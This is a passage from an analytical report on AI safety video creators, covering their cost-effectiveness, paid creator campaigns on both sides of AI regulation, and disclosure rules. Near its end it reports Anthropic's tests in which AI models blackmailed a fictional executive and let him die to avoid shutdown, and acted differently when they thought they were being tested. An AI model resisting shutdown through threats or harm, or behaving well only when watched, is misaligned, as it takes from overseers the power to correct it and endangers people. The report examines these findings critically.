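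Miles's case shows how much the remaining choices matter. In his comment he supplied actual watch time for his channel, an estimate for the Computerphile videos, and a total of about $300,000 in grants. Chen explained that the original $1 million was meant to include the value of unpaid work. Depending on which of these figures one accepts, the same career looks mediocre or excellent before anyone has applied a quality weight:

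| Videos counted | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own channel, first estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 |
| Own channel, YouTube's records | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 |
| Own channel and Computerphile | 143.7 million | $1 million | 144 |
| Own channel and Computerphile | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 |

The first row understates Miles's cost-effectiveness because it ignores most of his viewers, while the last overstates it because it leaves out his unpaid years and whatever Computerphile spent.

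Abramovitch's scores are also hard to interpret for channels that earn revenue, because he subtracts earnings from costs. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution had cost about $750,000 and earned about $500,000, so it counts as costing $250,000. As earnings approach costs, the score rises towards infinity, and for a profitable channel it is meaningless. Abramovitch acknowledged that the podcast "somewhat breaks" his formulas. A donor also has little reason to compare a channel that can support itself with one that would close without a grant.

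Shapira objected that the method undervalues young channels, arguing that Nvidia would also have scored badly in its first year and that much of the value of Doom Debates lies in the chance that it will grow. Abramovitch preferred to measure only past results, because otherwise every creator would argue that their channel was about to grow rapidly.

### Whether a minute is the right unit

Michael Dickens, another commenter, doubted that the hundredth minute someone watches is worth as much as the first, so he ranked the channels again by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, followed by AI in Context with 36 and Species with 35. Miles had 7, Rational Animations 5 and Doom Debates 1. When Dickens combined views and viewer-minutes in a geometric mean, TikTok fell to fifth and AI in Context moved to first, just ahead of Species. The position of these two channels is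 the most reliable part of the ranking because they did well by both measures.

Abramovitch asked when anyone had ever acted because of a video under a minute long. He thought that value grows only slightly more slowly than viewing time, and would rather have five or six million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. Spartz noted that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short video than for a view of a long one. These prices are independent evidence that longer videos influence people more, but they concern selling products, and a viewer may need less persuasion to try a meal kit than to accept an argument about superintelligence.

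One reader compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a charity hands out, when what matters is how many cases of malaria it prevents. Trazzi developed this objection in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025). If donors want viewers to do something, Trazzi argued, they should replace minutes with the number of actions per view:

**quality-adjusted views = views × Qa × Qf × Qm × successful calls to action per view**

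Trazzi's example was a Siliconversations video that urged people to email their representatives through a tool made by ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A Rational Animations video made with ControlAI had 1.4 million views, but Trazzi heard from people at both organisations that it produced many fewer emails. The Rational Animations video would rank higher by viewer-minutes.

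Counting actions favours videos that encourage quick actions, and Trazzi acknowledged that this could be short-sighted. A video that starts someone on a slow career change would score nothing for years. Trazzi therefore suggested comparing videos only with others that have the same purpose, such as introducing the subject or informing people already in the field. Donors would then have several short rankings and would still have to decide how to divide their money among the categories.

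### What drew people to AI in Context

The makers of AI in Context expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views for their first film. They got 8.9 million by December 2025. Their second, released on 2 October 2025, concerned an incident in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, began posting as a Nazi troll that called itself "MechaHitler", as 80,000 Hours' *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi* explains. The retrospective gives these figures for the two films:

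| December 2025 | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $50,000 | $64,000 |
| Total cost with staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Production time | 9 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Likes | 363,413 | 156,203 |
| Comments | 35,000 | 14,500 |
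| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | about $0.40 |

The cost of the second film is an estimate that uses the first film's staff hours, because nobody counted the hours again. On that estimate, the same team spent slightly more on the second film and got less than a third of the viewing. A donor who had judged the channel by its first film would have greatly overestimated how much viewing the next $170,000 would buy. Chana Messinger, who leads the video team, had warned in a comment on the EA Forum version of the cost analysis that people should expect the second film to do less well.

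The retrospective credits the first film's success to its story, cinematic look, strong opening and emotional ending. It also praises Floyd for understanding the subject well and coming across as earnest. The cinematic look was partly luck, since the team had planned something closer to an ordinary news explainer but its director came from film-making. The makers think the MechaHitler film did less well because its story trails off in the second half and people had less reason to share it. Links from outside YouTube brought 4% of the first film's traffic and 1.1% of the second's.

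These explanations are guesses from two cases, and some of the evidence fits them poorly. Viewers watched a larger share of the MechaHitler film, which would be surprising if its story had lost them. Both films had the same presenter and high production values, so neither factor can explain why one had three times the audience of the other. The makers also saw no obvious jump in views after a public recommendation from Hank Green, a YouTuber with a very large following.

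AI safety channels have better evidence about titles and thumbnails, the preview images for videos. YouTube can show different thumbnails to different viewers and report which one does best. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, the team makes dozens for each film, mostly after release, and runs each test for about six hours. It has found that large text works well, graphs are "surprisingly strong", and the host's face helps only sometimes. The team finds it hard to predict the winners, and its one attempt to test thumbnails before release with paid advertisements was a poor guide to how they would perform. These tests measure what makes people click, but not what they think after watching.

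Writing a script takes three or four weeks and is the main obstacle to making more films. Filming takes about three days, and editing takes more than a month, with editing rounds that can involve 200 comments. Viewers' comments on the films were mostly positive, and 97.3% of those who rated the AI 2027 film liked it. Some viewers called it alarmist or too speculative, and EA Forum readers questioned how it presented the forecast. Some viewers of the MechaHitler film complained that it was too hard on Musk, and others that it was too soft.

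The channel continued to grow in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reported in March that the MechaHitler film had passed three million views and that the video team had doubled in size. The third film presents the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The makers wrote on the EA Forum that they felt they had been "circling around the central message" and wanted to set out one complete argument that people could lose control of AI. By May 2026 the AI 2027 film had passed 10 million views and the third film one million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026). The channel had also won a Webby, an award for online work, in a category the public votes on.

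Each film has so far had a smaller audience than the one before. The later ones have had less time to gather views, but the first had nearly two million within a week. Costs are rising. The advertisement lists four full-time staff and offers a fifth at least $109,000 a year for remote work. If the four earn that much, their salaries alone come to $436,000 a year. The team released three long films in its first ten months, so the whole programme's cost per film is probably well above the $160,000 attributed to the first. The team is planning a second channel and considering Chinese platforms such as Bilibili, which could spread the cost over more viewers.

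### Who watched, and what they learned

The AI in Context team says in the retrospective that it does not have good data on who watches or whether watching changes what people do. The team thinks an hour of viewing may be worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. For the AI 2027 film, viewing equivalent to one hour of reading would then cost between $0.34 and $34. The team considers even the higher figure reasonable compared with the charity's other programmes, but with a hundredfold range, it can infer little about the value of viewing from watch time.

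One person can account for several views of a video. Trazzi's impression is that people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels, so adding up the channels' views would count the same enthusiasts many times. Dickens proposed a rough correction in which, if a channel normally gets 10,000 views and one video gets 100,000, the extra 90,000 are treated as new people. By that test, the most-viewed videos from Species and AI in Context must have reached many people outside the usual audience. They still reached only a small part of the public. Even if ten million views each came from a different American adult, that would be less than 4% of American adults, and many of the viewers live elsewhere.

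Platforms give creators some facts about their viewers. Trazzi could see that a third of the TikTok audience was American and that 61% was over 35. These reports don't include what viewers believed beforehand, which is a serious gap on YouTube because its recommendations target people who are likely to click. As the AI 2027 film spread beyond newsletter readers, the proportion of people who clicked on it went up. The new viewers may have been curious about an unfamiliar subject, or they may already have been worried about AI. Curious viewers might have changed their minds, but those who were already worried had much less room to.

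It is also unclear how much of the argument people heard. The average viewing time for the AI 2027 film was about ten minutes out of 34, and the advice on what to do comes at the end. Total viewer-minutes combine the people who watched all of it with the many who left early. Likes are no more informative, since only about 4% of views led to one and a person can enjoy a well-made film without believing it. When the third film came out, a commenter on the EA Forum thought it might be too technical for a general audience and asked whether the makers had tested the script on anyone. A few hundred people who had never heard the argument would be enough for such a test, in which they would watch the film and then try to explain it.

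## Paid creator campaigns for and against AI safety

To reach millions of people, an advocacy group can pay creators who already have an audience instead of spending years building its own channel. The videos on the advocacy group ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and the first months of 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April. One video it paid another channel to make received 1.6 million. Investors and executives who want light regulation of AI also pay creators, and each side accuses the other of buying public opinion.

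### ControlAI's sponsored videos

ControlAI (2026) counts 14 videos published with creators between December 2024 and January 2026, and says those creators have more than 20 million subscribers combined. The subscriber total is a poor guide to how many people watched, because many subscribers skip any given video and some subscribe to several of the channels. A single large channel could also account for the whole total. Veritasium, a science channel whose hosts AI safety groups have approached, has more than 20 million subscribers by itself.

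The Philadelphia Inquirer gives view counts for two of the sponsored videos: the one with 1.6 million views and an episode of the science channel SciShow with 1.8 million. Together they had more than 400 times the views of ControlAI's own channel. They are probably among the most popular of the 14, so multiplying their average by 14 would exaggerate the campaign's reach.

ControlAI sponsored the SciShow episode *We've Lost Control of AI*, presented by Hank Green. Most YouTube sponsors buy a minute or so that viewers can skip in a video about something else, but this whole episode was about ControlAI's own cause. That is more valuable to an advocacy group than an ordinary advertisement, and it makes it harder for viewers to tell the sponsor's message from the channel's own judgement. It is not clear how much say ControlAI had over the script.

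ControlAI's summary of its results omits fees and donors' names. Abramovitch and Chen calculated viewer-minutes per dollar for the safety channels, but outsiders can't do the same for these videos without knowing the fees. ControlAI also counts the messages people sent to lawmakers through its website, which is a more direct measure of what it wanted from viewers.

### The Future of Life Institute's accelerator

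The Future of Life Institute gives grants to creators through its Digital Media Accelerator, which began in 2025. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the program had funded 30 projects by April 2026. According to the application form, the institute planned to spend $100,000 a month. A year's spending at that rate would average $40,000 per project, but actual payments may have been quite different.

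Through its *Digital Media Accelerator*, the Future of Life Institute offers funding to creators, preferably those who already have a following and will keep covering AI safety in their regular output. Its examples of fundable work include a TikTok account with daily AI news, a newsletter explaining research papers, and an education channel's short series on jobs. In September 2026, the institute began prioritising work on harms and incidents involving advanced AI, the ways people could lose control of it, and the industry's "race-to-replace" people.

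The institute's terms do not include a script, so it influences what audiences hear mainly by choosing whom to fund. It tells applicants on its page that AI companies are "recklessly racing" towards systems they cannot control, so a creator who thinks AGI risk is nonsense is unlikely to apply and even less likely to get a grant. As a result, the funded videos can lean heavily one way even if every creator is sincere.

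The institute requires all the creators it supports to disclose that support "in a manner appropriate for their platform", which leaves the wording and placement to them. A line at the bottom of a video description might satisfy the requirement, though few viewers would read it.

Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the institute also spent $8 million on advertisements in key American states, in which a mother described her child's suicide as a reason to regulate AI. It also describes a recruitment page for a campaign called Protect What's Human, where a public relations firm sought builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans to appear as creators. These people would be trusted because they seem ordinary, unlike a science presenter hired for their expertise.

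### The Frame Fellowship

Frame trains creators instead of commissioning videos from them. Mox, a San Francisco workspace, proposed this approach in September 2025 in *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, which outlined a three-month programme for 20 people. Mox argued that each dollar spent on AI safety video bought about 120 viewer-minutes and called this "attention arbitrage". Austin Chen, who had helped produce the cost analysis of AI safety channels, then founded Frame with Akshyae Singh, a recent graduate who had turned down a consulting job after reading AI 2027.

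The first fellowship ran for eight weeks from January to March 2026. An applicant's funding request on Manifund lists Manifund, Mox and Singh's company Explainable as the organisers, and ControlAI among the partners. *The Frame Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website, advertised flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production resources.

In return, fellows had to devote 60% of their content during the eight weeks to AI's impact on society. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives workplace automation and the risk of catastrophe as examples, so a fellow could meet the requirement without mentioning extinction. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT to an audience about 70% female, mostly covers AI in relation to work. Other fellows made videos about OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon or explained a graph of how quickly AI agents are improving.

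In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, Singh (2026) reports that Frame's 11 fellows, selected from more than 150 applicants, produced over 260 pieces of content with an estimated seven million views, or about 27,000 per piece. The AI 2027 film alone had more views than the whole cohort, but Frame was also trying to improve the fellows' later work. Singh reports that many of them increased their reach between two and twelve times. Since Frame selected people who were already ambitious and gave them eight weeks to work full time, some would probably have grown anyway.

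About 60% of the fellows later received funding, contracts or partnerships from groups such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety. One of them, Mateus De Sousa, got a content strategy job at Seismic and a year of funding from the Future of Life Institute. Such support gives creators more time to make good videos, but also a financial reason not to change their minds about AGI risk.

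The second fellowship, from September to November 2026, had closer ties to advocacy groups. Frame Fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* introduces 14 creators, several of whom were to work inside AI safety organisations. One investigative journalist, with past work for The New York Times and PBS, was to produce videos with The Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* describes another Bay Area bootcamp for creators and calls its theory of change "a bit nebulous".

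Singh had earlier tried an approach much closer to ordinary influencer marketing. In *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program*, Singh (2025) asked donors for up to $55,000 to pay more than 100 creators with between 10,000 and 100,000 followers. A video would earn $100 for 5,000 to 50,000 views after a week, $200 for up to 100,000, and $400 for more than that. Creators would get a brief with talking points, images and "narrative hooks", but could choose how to present them. Singh's team would check each video for accuracy before publication.

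Ten creators had already made more than 15 videos under this model, with over a million views. Several of the videos were about biases and preferences in chatbots rather than human extinction. The proposal had raised no money six days before its deadline. It sets rules for payment and review but none for disclosing the payments to viewers, which is surprising because the scheme depends on small creators seeming "authentic and relatable".

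### The industry's campaign

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its supporters include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Palantir's cofounder Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity. In October 2025 it set up an offshoot, Build American AI, to run advertisements about issues rather than candidates. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), the main goal was to have the federal government regulate AI instead of the states.

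In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz described the group's influencer campaign in WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* ("dark money" is political spending by groups that do not have to name their donors). In the campaign's first phase, lifestyle influencers praised American AI. Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million followers, posed in front of an American flag on Instagram and said that AI let her focus on what mattered most. In the second phase, a marketing agency called SM4 offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the danger of China winning the AI race.

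Lorenz learned of this because SM4 invited her to take part, and other creators confirmed receiving similar offers. The sample messages included "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US". A creator who used that line would be passing off a sponsor's message as their own recent discovery. Josh Murphy, an ecologist with more than 130,000 followers, ignored the offer and told WIRED that mixing generic praise for AI with attacks on China felt off.

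Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, defended the campaign as part of an effort to reach "the broadest possible audience" with a message about American leadership and the economic benefits of AI. He also presented it as a response, saying that "dark money doomer groups have spent millions spreading misinformation". WIRED's evidence for the offers and the source of Strahle's payment is good, but it doesn't establish how many creators accepted, how many people watched or what viewers thought afterwards.

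A later investigation suggests that hidden payments are more widespread. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, identified more than 80 influencers on X who were probably paid to share articles about AI. Most of the articles favoured the industry, attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", or defended selling Nvidia's chips to China. Only three were cautious about AI. One post had an advertising label and named Build American AI, but most gave no sign of payment.

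Model Republic found the posts by following their links, which passed through a tracking address before reaching the article. Many of the addresses contained the name of Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. This is strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but weaker evidence that every influencer received money, and it does not identify the client for most of the campaigns. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic has a side in this dispute, since its website links to The Midas Project's social media accounts as its own.

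The industry's groups have far more money than the safety groups' creator programmes, though most of it is for elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) gives figures from midyear filings, and Ecarma (2026), in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*, gives a later one for Build American AI:

| Group | Money | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
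| Leading the Future | $140 million received or pledged in total | April 2026 | WIRED |
| Leading the Future | $31.5 million in hand, after giving $20 million to two affiliates | End of June 2026 | Axios |
| Build American AI | $50 million in reserve, by its own statement | September 2026 | Ecarma |
| Public First Action (pro-safety) | $20 million from Anthropic | Early 2026 | Axios |
| Future of Life Institute's accelerator | $100,000 a month, planned | April 2026 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

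Comparing the first row with the last would misleadingly suggest that the industry outspends its critics on creators a hundred to one. The accelerator's planned budget would buy 240 videos a year at $5,000 each, and Build American AI may have bought more or fewer. Safety advocates also have election money. Public First Action has ties to three super PACs, one of which raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees.

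### What creators must disclose

American law treats a paid post differently depending on whether it promotes a product, a candidate or an opinion. For products, the main rules are the Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides. A creator must clearly disclose a "material connection" to a seller, such as a fee or a free holiday, if the audience would not expect the connection and it could affect how much they trust the recommendation. The commission can act against the company as well as the creator.

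The Federal Election Commission requires a "paid for by" notice on political committees' paid online advertisements, and on anyone else's that urge people to elect or defeat a candidate. When it updated its rules for the internet in 2022, it did not require influencers to tell their followers that a campaign had paid them. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the commission, so readers who search these reports can sometimes find the payment later.

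A video warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, or that China must not win the AI race, usually falls outside the rules on both commercial and election advertising because it offers nothing for sale and names no candidate. The Federal Trade Commission also has limited power over nonprofits, unless they operate for their members' profit. ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and Build American AI can therefore pay creators to express opinions with few legal duties to viewers.

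Build American AI's first phase is the harder case because the Endorsement Guides define a product broadly enough to include a whole industry. A lifestyle influencer who tells followers to invest in American-made AI might therefore be endorsing a product. Strahle labeled the video as an advertisement but did not name the payer. Followers could tell from the label that someone wanted to persuade them, but not that it was an offshoot of a super PAC backed by AI executives. Build American AI does not have to report its donors, so even a follower who discovered its name could not get a full list of them.

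YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion, then shows viewers a short notice that does not name the sponsor. Viewers could find out who had paid for the SciShow episode because critics soon made videos about ControlAI's role. Creators who follow the Future of Life Institute's requirement go further than the law seems to demand.

In September 2026 the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said a lobbying organisation had offered to pay her for a video saying AI would destroy humanity. According to Huxiu's retelling, the organisation would not say who funded it and had already written the script, including which papers to cite and when to show fear on camera. Hossenfelder refused. The story rests on her account alone, and nothing in it connects the offer to ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute or Frame.

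### The charge that donors manufacture concern

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. He has since launched an AI super PAC. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's memes take up a similar theme, casting effective altruists as the enemy. Chris Lehane of OpenAI went further, blaming "doomers" and their rhetoric for a firebomb attack on the home of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

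Some YouTubers make nearly the opposite accusation against the same sponsors, that their warnings serve the AI industry. In *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, a software professional with four decades of experience asks whether SciShow and other educational channels have become the industry's public relations arm. He argues that talk of extinction makes AI sound more powerful than it is, and that technology executives would rather have people worry about science fiction than about disinformation, unemployment and human rights. A companion video, *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*, disputes the SciShow episode's comparison of AI with the Manhattan Project and investigates ControlAI, the episode's sponsor.

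These accusations are hard to reconcile. If the warnings have turned consumers against AI, as Sacks believes, they have been bad public relations for the industry. The YouTuber also objects to the idea that nobody can stop AI, but ControlAI aims to stop superintelligence and wants a law against it. The complaint about neglected harms is more persuasive, because an hour-long conversation about extinction takes time from other subjects. But many videos by Frame's fellows covered the kinds of harm the critic wants people to discuss.

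The link to Anthropic gives the charge of self-interest more substance. Two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, invested early in Anthropic, and super PACs with industry money say that the movement promotes regulation that would favour the company. Some donors could therefore profit if regulation hurt Anthropic's competitors, but the investments don't show that anyone donates for this reason. ControlAI's proposed ban would also apply to Anthropic, so it would be odd for the company's allies to fund a campaign for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Anthropic has said effective governance of AI requires more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself.

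Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, denied that advocates raise the alarm to help AI laboratories. But he saw "a real risk" that many advocates are too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. This worry is more plausible than a plot, since people usually go easy on friends and former colleagues without being told to.

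ControlAI sponsors videos because it thinks too few people are aware of the danger from AI, and its founder, Andrea Miotti, wants creators to help change that. This reason makes sense for an organisation that believes in the danger, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the danger is imaginary and sees the public's lack of awareness as good sense.

Green replied for the creators that they aimed to expose viewers to a variety of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and with a coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'", Green wrote, but added that the technology is very weird. This is good evidence that ControlAI's money did not buy Green's opinion. It is less reassuring about sponsorship in general, because Green presented an episode about losing control of AI, which drew 1.8 million views,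 while doubting the outcome that most worries the sponsor. Viewers who trusted Green's judgement may have assumed that Green was more alarmed.

Payment also doesn't make a claim false. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about a story on its legal threats against nonprofits. The company objected to the reporter being paid through a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which also publishes Transformer, but not to the reporting itself. Readers have good reason to want to know about such a payment, but they would still have to check the story's claims.

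Sacks's main claim is that people would worry less without the donors. Funding records alone cannot settle whether this is true, but their dates rule out some versions of the claim. ControlAI's sponsored videos began in December 2024 at the earliest, the Future of Life Institute's accelerator in 2025 and Frame in 2026. Google searches for "AI extinction" had already peaked in May 2023, so none of the three caused that peak. By then, the same donors had been paying for research institutes and advocacy for a decade, and a defender of Sacks could point to that earlier funding. But many other things could have caused worry in that period, including the release of ChatGPT.

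The public's priorities also fit the theory badly. Donors have done most to spread the fear of extinction, yet Seismic found that people worry more about job losses and damage to human relationships. But donors now also pay for messages about these other worries, such as the Future of Life Institute's advertisements about a child's suicide and Frame's videos about work, so a future rise in those worries will be harder to interpret.

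Ecarma reported in September 2026 that the industry group Build American AI was spending tens of millions of dollars to make voters like data centres, while majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters opposed building more of them. The advertisements are unlikely to have caused this opposition. The group was probably spending so much because voters were already hostile, and safety groups may likewise have started hiring creators because they could see that the public was ready to listen.

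## What the videos and posts say about AGI risk

Creators with large audiences have to explain AGI risk to people who have never heard of it. At a Frame event in Berkeley, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research warned creators against specialist terms such as "mesa-optimizers" (trained systems that pursue goals of their own), because "no one will understand you". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Ladish has had more success telling strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die", which usually makes them ask to hear more.

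Creators then have to explain how AGI might kill everyone, or at least why anyone should believe that it might. Six frames recur in their videos and posts: stories of AI takeover, laboratory findings presented as warning signs, appeals to experts, analogies, the race to build AGI, and jokes. Many videos combine several of these frames.

### Six recurring frames

In May 2026 Drew Spartz's channel, Species, released *The First 48 Hours of an AI Civil War*, subtitled "A Realistic Scenario", according to *Species*, Social Discovery's listing of the channel's videos. Spartz said that "telling stories" about AI disaster evokes "the most primal caveman emotion". A takeover story also describes how a computer program could hurt people, which the abstract argument leaves unexplained.

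Every added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely. If a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has about a 17% chance of happening. Other sequences could lead to the same ending, so the total risk might be much higher, but a viewer who has seen only one story cannot tell whether it is.

Other creators start with something an AI system has already done in a laboratory. This is stronger evidence than a story because viewers can look up the experiment. But a short retelling usually leaves out the details of how the researchers set up the situation, which viewers need to judge whether the same thing would happen elsewhere.

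Liron Shapira's show Doom Debates relies partly on the standing of its guests. Its funding appeal, *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, begins its list of guests with Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. Levitt's prize was for chemistry, though, and a guest on a debate show may disagree with the host. People who can't judge a technical argument are right to ask what experts think, but experts disagree so widely about the danger that a producer can get almost any answer by choosing which expert to invite.

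Former employees of AI companies have a different kind of authority. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that AI development "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*, according to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026). An insider may know what a company is building but know no more than outsiders about what it will eventually do. The comparison with *Terminator* uses a familiar image of hostile robots, but the argument for AGI risk doesn't require AI to be hostile or to have a robot body.

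Analogies are just as quick to grasp. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Kat Woods, who wants to slow AI development, said that "we are creating a new species, essentially". This conveys that AI might compete with people, as people competed with other animals. It also suggests that AI will have an animal's drive to survive, which is disputed. On another episode, Gabriel Alfour imagined someone discovering how to build nuclear weapons for less than a thousand dollars. Alfour said that a world with strong enough institutions would be excited about the engineering uses, whereas ours would be afraid. The comparison explains why a powerful technology can be dangerous in a badly governed world, but not how AI could escape the control of people with good intentions, because a bomb has no goals.

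According to the race frame, companies keep building something their own staff call dangerous because each expects a rival to build it anyway. Coxon's resignation post uses this frame. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026) summarises the post as a warning that big AI companies are racing to create technology that could well kill everyone within a few years, but rejects the claim. A viewer can also accept that there is a race and conclude that their own side should move faster. Build American AI paid influencers to spread that conclusion about the race with China.

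Jokes require the least effort from an audience. ControlAI has worked with creators on videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The title parodies online ads for miracle cures, but it also suggests that viewers can do something. The joke doesn't explain why AI might kill people, and viewers who don't already know may not be able to tell whether its maker is serious.

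### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Spartz's video with 10 million views flopped at first, when its title had the word "blackmail". By his account, it became a hit after he changed the word to "murder", based on a detail deep in an Anthropic research paper. A transcript in Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025) lets readers compare the video with the experiment.

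The researchers tested 16 leading models from several companies. They gave each model a goal and access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini threatened to reveal the affair in about 95% of runs, and several other models did so in about 80%.

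The murder comes from a second scenario, described in Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened*. Kyle was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and an automatic alert was about to summon the emergency services. The model could cancel the alert, but it was instructed to do so only if it was certain the alarm was false. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek cancelled the alert in 94% of runs.

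The researchers ran this scenario 100 times per model. The software developer Simon Willison notes on his blog that they also ran a version that gave the model no reason to let Kyle die, and excluded any model that cancelled the alert more than 1% of the time there. This control shows that the remaining models were not cancelling alerts by mistake. Willison adds that only three models let Kyle die in fewer than half the runs: Claude Sonnet 4 (22%), GPT-4.5 Preview (7%) and Claude Sonnet 3.7 (0%).

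Spartz did not invent the finding, but the word "murder" misleads because Kyle was not a real person. Spartz tells viewers that the researchers "set up a scenario" and ran a "sting operation", and near the end mentions "a safe and controlled setting", but never says outright that Kyle was imaginary. By contrast, Fortune (2025), the first source Spartz cites, called the earlier blackmail result a "fictional test" in its summary. A popular streamer opens Asmongold TV's *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown* by repeating that an AI "literally" attempted murder, and remarks "that was pretty fast, huh?"

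The word "sting" does suggest a defence of the title. Someone who hires an undercover police officer as a hitman has tried to have a person killed, even though nobody was in danger, because they believed the arrangement was real. It is harder to tell whether a model believes anything, but there is some evidence. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of runs when it classified the scenario as real, and in 6.5% when it classified it as a test. Spartz infers that the model behaves well when it thinks people are watching. These figures cover only blackmail by one model, so they don't show whether the models in the server-room scenario took it to be real.

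Anthropic's researchers later offered another explanation, after noticing that Claude was a bit more likely to attempt blackmail when the scenario gave it a name such as "Alex". They suggested that a model with a fictional name may set aside its safety training and act as if it were in a dramatic story, IFLScience reported. A model that does this with access to a real company's email is still dangerous, but developers might be able to train the habit out of it. Spartz, by contrast, presents resistance to shutdown as something that any AI able to plan ahead will develop.

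Several of Spartz's other statements go beyond the evidence:

- **The researchers "didn't even hint" at blackmail.** They did not ask for it, but *Good Models, Bad Choices* describes conditions that pressed the models to choose between abandoning their goal and misbehaving. In a run that Willison quotes, GPT-4.5 reasons that nobody else would carry out the shutdown if Kyle were gone. The scenario had made his death an unusually complete solution.
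- **"Claude Sonnet" tried to kill Kyle more than 90% of the time.** Two versions of Claude Sonnet were among the three models with the lowest rates, so this can only be true of some other version.
- **The "godfathers of AI" endorse the results.** Spartz's list of references, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, has no entry for this claim. It does cite clips of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, but dates both to 2024, before the experiment.

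The video is better than its title in other ways. Spartz reports that telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, a large improvement that still leaves a worrying rate. He also explains why training can produce unwanted behaviour. In one example, an algorithm that had to design the fastest creature it could in a simulation produced a very tall one that fell over. Viewers who watched this far learned part of the argument for AGI risk.

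Other people covered the same experiment more carefully without making it dull. In *When Will AI Models Blackmail You, and Why?*, AI Explained asks whether the models "*want* this" and includes a chapter on whether they realised they were in a scenario. The legal scholar Peter Salib also wrote that the models were willing to attempt murder, but he began with "In recent simulations". Adding the word "simulated" would have made Spartz's title accurate too. Nobody knows whether it would have lost him many of his 10 million views, because he reported only the effect of replacing one word with another.

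### The AI 2027 film and its missing caveats

AI in Context's film about AI 2027 dramatises a forecast in which a leading American company uses AI to speed up its own research while racing a Chinese rival. In one of the two endings, the resulting superintelligence kills everyone. Viewers in 2025 could not check the forecast the way they could check a video about an experiment, so the main question about the film's accuracy was whether it made clear how uncertain the forecast was.

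A commenter on the EA Forum argued that the film should have stressed several caveats:

- The forecast depends on its authors' intuitions. Viewers who neither share nor trust them have little reason to accept its dates.
- Critics of the forecast's mathematical model say that its structure largely determines the result, whatever data go into it.
- The forecast leans on a graph by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, of how long a task AI can complete. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called it "misguided" to predict future abilities from this graph. Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, thought its errors too serious for any meaningful conclusion.
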